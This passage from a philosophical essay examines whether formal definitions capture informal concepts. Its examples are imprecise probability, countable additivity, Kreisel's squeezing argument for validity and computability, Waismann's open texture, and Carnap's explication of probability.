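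This theory has derivations much like those for probabilism. Konek reports that David Ríos Insua, and later Shiri Alon and Ehud Lehrer, proved that a believer's comparisons fit a set of probability functions exactly when they meet a few basic conditions and a modified version of Scott's condition. The modified version doesn't require the believer to compare every pair of propositions.

The betting argument has a similar variant. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* examines the argument when a set of probabilities represents a person's beliefs. Suppose a man's probabilities for rain range from 0.4 to 0.6. He buys a $1 bet on rain only for 40 cents or less and sells one only for 60 cents or more. Any one function in his set gives each deal an expected gain of at least zero, so no combination of these deals can be certain to lose. He therefore avoids Dutch books without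 a precise credence, and the betting argument excludes him only if it requires him to buy and sell at the same price. All the arguments for probabilism assume precise credences, and if one weakens that premise, the same methods lead to a different theory.

Dempster-Shafer theory also allows more than probabilism does. It lets a person have little belief in a proposition and little in its negation, as in the earlier example of the urn with an unknown proportion of black balls. Its belief functions include every probability function and many functions that are not probabilities.

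Ranking theory, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed in the 1980s, differs more. It assigns each proposition a degree of disbelief, where 0 means that a person doesn't disbelieve it and higher numbers mean firmer disbelief. The rank of "A or B" is the lower of the ranks of A and B, and the rank of "A and B" is the rank of B plus the rank of A given B. Suppose a driver has to cross three bridges and assigns rank 2 to the closure of each. "At least one bridge is closed" then also has rank 2, so she believes that all three are open as firmly as she believes that any one of them is. A probabilist with independent credences of 0.1 in each closure would have credence 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27, that at least one is closed. Ranking theory suits people who simply believe things and reason from them, rather than letting small risks add up as probabilists do. Neither theory seems to be a rescaled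 version of the other.

These theories do all imply that something is wrong with paying 60 cents for each bet on the weather. A set of probability functions never supports buying both bets at those prices, belief functions never give a proposition and its negation more than 1 in total, and ranking theory rules out disbelieving both a proposition and its negation. But this shared requirement is much weaker than the sum rule, which also forbids credences in rain and no rain that add up to less than 1.

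### Infinitely many tickets

Probabilists also disagree about which laws a rational person's credences must obey. The sum rule covers two exclusive propositions, and therefore any finite number. Kolmogorov added a stronger rule, countable additivity, which extends the sum rule to an infinite sequence of exclusive propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this stronger rule controversial, and de Finetti rejected it.

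In a lottery with one ticket for every positive whole number and exactly one winning ticket, someone might think that all the tickets are equally likely to win. She must then give each ticket credence 0, since any equal credence above 0 would add up to more than 1 over enough tickets. By countable additivity, her credence that some ticket wins must be 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0, although she is certain that one will. Countable additivity therefore rules out treating the tickets alike, which de Finetti thought she should be free to do.

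A betting argument can support either side. If the woman has credence 0 in each ticket, she should be willing to give away a one-dollar bet on any of them. If she gives away a bet on every ticket, she is certain to lose a dollar. But this takes infinitely many bets, and she is not certain to lose if she gives away only finitely many. The derivation from comparisons is no more decisive, because Regoli shows that it yields countable additivity only with a further condition about infinite sequences of events.

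*Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle* (Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues, 2023) considers the objection that the reasons for countable additivity would also imply a stronger principle: if every proposition in a collection has probability 0, then the probability that at least one of them is true is also 0, however large the collection. A pointer that is equally likely to stop anywhere on a dial has probability 0 of stopping at any exact point, so on this principle it would have probability 0 of stopping at all. Anyone who accepts countable additivity but wants to allow such a pointer needs a reason to apply the principle to as many propositions as there are whole numbers, but not to as many as there are points on a circle.

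## Was there one definite concept to capture?

Convergence and derivation arguments both assume that the informal concept already had a definite extension. If nothing before 1936 settled which functions were calculable by rule, the definitions of that year had no correct class to agree on. A derivation likewise has to start from requirements that the concept imposes, and people's use of the word may not impose any single set of requirements.

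### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Kreisel made the best case for this assumption in the 1960s, using the concept of logical validity. A sentence is logically valid if it is true because of its form, whatever its non-logical words mean and whatever things exist. "If everyone loves someone, then there is someone whom everyone loves" is not valid, because it becomes false if it is about whole numbers instead of people and "loves" means "is less than". Every number is less than some number, but no number is greater than every number. Logicians call a set of objects with an interpretation of the non-logical words a model, and they call a model that makes a sentence false, as this one does, a countermodel to the sentence.

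Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, reconstruct Kreisel's argument, which covers formulas of first-order logic:

1. Every provable formula is intuitively valid, because the axioms are valid and the rules lead only from valid formulas to valid ones.
2. Every intuitively valid formula holds in all models, since a model in which it failed would be a countermodel.
3. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every formula that holds in all models is provable.
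4. Therefore the intuitively valid formulas are exactly the provable ones, and exactly those that hold in all models.

Philosophers call this a squeezing argument because the informal concept lies between two exact ones, which the theorem proves equivalent. The theorem rules out a formula that holds in every model but fails for a collection too large to be a set, such as the collection of all sets. Models are sets, so holding in every model doesn't by itself guarantee that a formula is true of such a collection. But the theorem shows that any formula that holds in every model is provable, and so is true of these collections too.

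The argument combines derivation with convergence. Its first two steps state what the informal concept requires, and the third is an equivalence theorem. An equivalence theorem alone doesn't rule out that all the definitions are too narrow, which is why Kreisel asked what excludes a systematic error. The first step shows that provability is not too wide, and the second shows that truth in all models is not too narrow, so if the two coincide, both match the informal concept.

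The argument also doesn't have to assume that validity is definite. In *Squeezing arguments*, Smith (2010) compares validity with "tall". Every man over seven feet is tall and every tall man is over five feet, but many men in between are borderline cases. When the outer concepts coincide, there can be no borderline cases between them. Anyone who accepts the first two steps without reservation must therefore agree that validity is definite for first-order formulas, even if nobody can explain validity exactly.

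The history of logic gives Kreisel some support. Logicians recognised that Gottlob Frege's rules of 1879 were valid long before anyone defined truth in a model. Gödel proved the completeness theorem in 1929, but Dean and Kurokawa believe that the modern definition of validity did not appear in print until 1956. Gödel did not need that definition because he needed only the facts that a valid formula holds in every model whose objects are the natural numbers, and that a formula that holds in all of those models is provable.

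Smith doubts, however, that people have a single intuitive concept of validity. Classical logicians hold that "the cup contains water" does not logically imply "the cup contains H2O", and that a contradiction does imply that the moon is made of cheese. Others find it absurd that a contradiction should imply something irrelevant. In Smith's account, people start with a jumble of ideas, sharpen them informally in one of several directions, and only then reach an exact definition. Kreisel's argument applies to the last stage, where it shows that the classically sharpened concept of validity has a definite extension before anyone has made the concept fully exact.

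Other logicians can make "valid" precise in different ways. Stephen Read has pointed out that someone who prefers another logic can run the same argument with that logic's rules, provided it has its own completeness theorem. Even a successful squeezing argument settles only the concept's extension, that is, which arguments are valid. *Validity, the squeezing argument and alternative semantic systems* describes a case from syllogistic in which one set of rules exactly fits two accounts of validity based on different classes of structures.

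### Squeezing computability

Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, applies the method to computability:

1. Every recursive function is calculable by an effective method.
2. Every function calculable by an effective method is computable by a Kolmogorov-Uspensky procedure.
3. Every function computable by such a procedure is recursive.

Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspensky described these procedures in the 1950s. Turing's clerk works on a tape of fixed shape, but real clerks insert extra sheets and throw old ones away. In a Kolmogorov-Uspensky procedure, the symbols are in cells, and arrows lead from each cell to its neighbours. At each step, the clerk works on one patch of this network and can replace it with another with new cells and arrows. Each procedure has its own finite limits on the number of different symbols, the number of arrows from a cell, the size of a patch and the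 distance from one patch to the next.

These limits can be enormous. Smith allows a patch the size of a galaxy, which no clerk could take in at a glance. This is harmless because the concept in the second step only has to be wide enough to include every effectively computable function. The third step is a theorem, whose proof resembles that of Kleene's normal form theorem. Smith adds that the limits could even grow during the calculation, as long as a primitive recursive function bounds their growth.

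The second step is the disputed one, and Smith agrees that it is the hard one to establish. Since the first step is uncontroversial and the third is a theorem, anyone who thinks the Church-Turing thesis is false has to reject the second. *In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis* is a reply to Smith, and one of its authors thinks that human minds easily compute things that no Turing machine can. Smith defends the second step by asking which condition an effective method could break. It could not, for example, use infinitely many basic symbols, for the reason Turing gave. An extraordinary power of the mind would refute the second step only if people could use it by following fixed instructions without ingenuity.

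Timothy Chow raised a more general doubt about such arguments in a 2016 mailing-list discussion, *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*. He accepted that one can prove things about any exact concept that lies between two others, but pointed out that placing the informal concept there takes a further, non-mathematical judgement. The first two steps in both squeezes need this kind of judgement. That doesn't make them doubtful, but it means they are only as definite as people's grasp of the concept.

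Smith thinks a squeezing argument can't succeed if it starts from the rough idea of what "can be computed", because that idea doesn't specify whether people or machines do the computing, how much time they have, or which laws of nature apply.

### Waismann's cat and Euler's polyhedra

In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to expect such gaps. Suppose something that looks like a cat later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The way people have used the word "cat" doesn't settle whether it is a cat with strange properties or a member of a new species. Waismann called this feature of words open texture.

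Shapiro and Roberts (2019) distinguish open texture from ordinary vagueness in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. People can make "tall" more precise by choosing a height, but they can't make a rule in advance for every unexpected case. When one arises, they can decide how to apply the word, use it in two senses or invent new words. "Mother", for example, was clear enough until one woman could supply the egg and another could carry the child.

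Waismann thought mathematical terms were exempt. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, disagrees and uses the history of polyhedra, which the philosopher Imre Lakatos retold as a classroom dialogue in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976). Leonhard Euler noticed that if a polyhedron has V corners, E edges and F faces, then V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher in the dialogue proves the formula by imagining that the polyhedron is made of thin rubber, removing one face and stretching the rest flat. He then divides the flat figure into triangles and removes them until one is left.

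The pupils reply with a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. It has twice as many corners, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so the formula gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Some say it isn't a real polyhedron. Others restrict the theorem to shapes for which the proof works, or look for a more general theorem that covers the strange shapes too. Mathematicians had proved theorems about polyhedra since antiquity, but nothing they had said or done determined whether a hollow cube was one. They had to decide, and Shapiro points out that more than one decision led to good mathematics.

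### Was computability open-textured?

Shapiro argues that computability was open-textured in the early 1930s, and that the work of that decade sharpened it. If so, the Church-Turing thesis is partly a decision about how to use a word. Shapiro thinks it is a mistake to expect a definite answer to whether the new definition matched the old concept. Waismann had said much the same about whether the word "time" changed its meaning when people learned to measure time.

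One of Shapiro's examples is feasibility. Nobody could finish calculating Ackermann's function for the inputs 5 and 5, and some early critics of the thesis denied that such functions were computable. Another is partial functions, which have no value for some inputs. On the standard definition, an algorithm computes such a function if it gives the value when there is one and no output otherwise, usually because it runs forever. Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley argued in 2013 that the algorithm should also have to register that there is no value.

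This disagreement affects which functions count as computable. On the standard definition, the function φₙ(n) + 1 from the diagonal argument is computable, which is why the argument doesn't refute Turing's definition. On Oliver and Smiley's definition, the function is not computable, because an algorithm for it would have to recognise every machine that never stops.

But neither example casts much doubt on the thesis itself. The two definitions of computability for partial functions agree on every function that has a value for all inputs. Mathematicians did make a decision when they chose to ignore limits of time and paper. But if they had required methods to be usable in practice, fewer functions would have counted as computable, and Turing's proof that no method solves Hilbert's decision problem would still have worked. To reverse that result, they would have had to allow something that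 Hilbert's question plainly excluded, such as ingenuity or infinitely many steps.

### Vegetables, numbers and algorithms

Turing's comparison of "systematic method" with "vegetable" also suggests that the informal concept had gaps. In the manuscript, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he imagines discussing the word with greengrocers and microbiologists, or in a game of twenty questions. He asks whether coal is a vegetable or a mineral, and whether the lettuce he ate at lunch has become animal yet. A greengrocer and a botanist can classify tomatoes differently without either being wrong, because their purposes differ.

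Gurevich thinks the concept of an algorithm is still changing, much as the concept of number has. People first counted with whole numbers and later added fractions, real numbers, complex numbers and many other kinds. Algorithms now include parallel, random, quantum and learning ones, and there will surely be more, so it is risky to claim that all algorithms share a particular property. Gurevich expects people to become increasingly willing to call anything that works in practice effectively computable, and compares this with Turing's prediction that people would come to speak of machines as thinking.

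This is a good argument against a thesis about algorithms of every kind, but it doesn't show that the concept was indefinite in 1936. Before anyone accepted complex numbers, mathematicians said that no number had a square of −1. They were right about the real numbers, which were the ones they had in mind. Gurevich likewise regards the 1930s concept as robust, since people recognised an algorithm when they saw one. A wider concept need not make the thesis false, and Gurevich believes that the thesis can be proved for some newer kinds of algorithm, including those for quantum circuits.

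### Gödel's sharp concept

Gödel took the opposite view to Shapiro's. He thought a sharp concept of mechanical procedure had existed all along, but people had not perceived it sharply until Turing "brought us to the right perspective". He compared this to seeing an animal first from a distance and then from nearby. He considered Turing's definition "both correct and unique" and thought nobody who understood the question could choose a different one.

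The agreement among the 1930s definitions of computability is evidence that the concept was definite by the time these authors worked on it, but not that it had always been definite. A concept that had always been definite would explain the agreement, since the definitions would all describe the same thing. It would also fit Gödel's behaviour. He rejected Church's definition and was unsure of his own until he read Turing's analysis, which suggests that he was comparing them with something he already had in mind. But a person who had already decided to ignore limits of time and to exclude ingenuity would have behaved in the same way.

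Gödel's view is also hard to apply to every concept. Two principles seem to govern "same size". One, from Euclid, is that a whole is larger than any of its parts. The other is that two collections have the same size exactly when their members can be paired off. These principles conflict for infinite collections. The even numbers are part of the whole numbers, but we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. Georg Cantor kept the pairing principle, and Gödel thought that this was the only possible choice. As Shapiro notes, however, Paolo Mancosu showed in 2009 that a consistent theory can keep Euclid's principle instead, although it is less elegant. If there was one sharp concept of size, people could not tell from these principles which it was.

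### Carnap's explication and Strawson's objection

Carnap avoided the question of whether a formalisation matches a concept that was already sharp. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he held that an inexact concept gives no exact standard of correctness, so one should judge a proposed replacement by how satisfactory it is. He gave four criteria:

1. **Similarity.** In most cases where people have used the old concept, they can use the new one.
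2. **Exactness.** Explicit rules govern its use and connect it with other scientific concepts.
3. **Fruitfulness.** It helps people to state many general laws or theorems.
4. **Simplicity.** It is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

The similarity need not be close. "Fish" once covered whales, and zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one because they could say far more about the animals in the narrower group. Turing's definition does well on all four criteria. It agrees with people's judgements about the functions they have examined, its rules are exact, it led to proofs that many problems are unsolvable, and a short table can describe a machine.

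In a 1963 essay, the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that this method changes the subject. He argued that someone puzzled about an ordinary concept wants to understand that concept, and a scientific replacement doesn't help. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to a person who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many things, but that a specialised tool does some jobs better.

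Each was right about a different question. A zoologist can replace "fish" without answering anyone's question about the old word. But Hilbert had asked about methods in the existing sense, so Turing's replacement had to have the same extension as the existing concept, though not the same meaning. In *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, Rescorla (2007) accepts Church's thesis but denies that Turing's work analyzes the concept. A Turing machine operates on symbols, so one first has to say which symbols stand for which numbers, and Rescorla argues that this makes the analysis circular.

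### Carnap's two concepts of probability

Carnap thought that before replacing a concept, one should find out whether there is only one. He argued that "probability" can mean either the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis or the relative frequency of an event in the long run. Suppose someone knows that a coin lands on one side 70 per cent of the time, but not which side. Given this evidence, it seems right to assign heads a probability of 1/2. As a long-run frequency, however, the probability of heads is either 0.7 or 0.3. These answers don't contradict each other, because "probability" has a different meaning in each. Cox's theorem concerns something close to the first meaning.

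Separating the two meanings did not leave Carnap with a definite concept of confirmation. As Van Horn notes, Carnap made no attempt to derive the laws of probability. He simply required any adequate measure of confirmation to obey them. He then proposed one particular measure, without claiming that it was the only adequate one, and later replaced it with a whole family that depends on a positive number λ. If a person has seen n swans and w of them were white, the measure gives the next swan this probability of being white:

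(w + λ/2) / (n + λ).

After ten white swans out of ten, the result is 11/12 if λ is 2, but only 3/4 if λ is 10. A person with a larger λ learns more slowly from experience. All these measures obey the laws of probability, and the ordinary idea of good evidence doesn't determine which is correct.

A squeeze doesn't work for rational credence either. It would need a lower bound, but obeying the laws of probability is not enough to make someone rational, as the man who is certain that the Earth is flat shows. One could try a more modest concept, that of credences which fit together:

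1. Credences that obey the laws of probability fit together.
2. If credences fit together, a person can use them as prices for bets without being open to a sure loss.
3. By de Finetti's theorem, credences that are safe in this way obey the laws of probability.

The second step is again the weak one. Someone who has only a range for the probability of rain, and so no single price for a bet on it, may still have opinions that fit together in the ordinary sense. As with validity, the squeezing argument works only after people have made the concept more precise in a particular way, and advocates of belief functions or sets of probabilities make it precise in a different way.

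### What the arguments are worth to Carnap

If formalising a concept means replacing it, the convergence argument can't show that a definition has the right extension, because the old concept may not have had an exact one. Agreement between definitions is still an advantage, mainly because it makes them more fruitful. A theorem proved with Turing machines also holds for recursive functions, so mathematicians can use whichever is more convenient. But agreement isn't evidence that the definitions resemble the old concept, since equivalent definitions can all be unlike it. It also gives no basis for choosing between rival definitions that each have equivalent formulations, as several definitions of randomness do.

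A derivation is more useful to someone choosing a replacement for an informal concept, because its premises list the ways in which the new concept resembles the old one. Turing's restrictions hold for anyone who calculates by rule, and it is hard to think of a purpose for which someone would keep the concept of an effective method but drop one of the restrictions. Cox's premises suit only some purposes. Someone who wants her degrees of belief to show how much evidence she has might drop one of them, and Cox's theorem gives her no reason to change what she wants.
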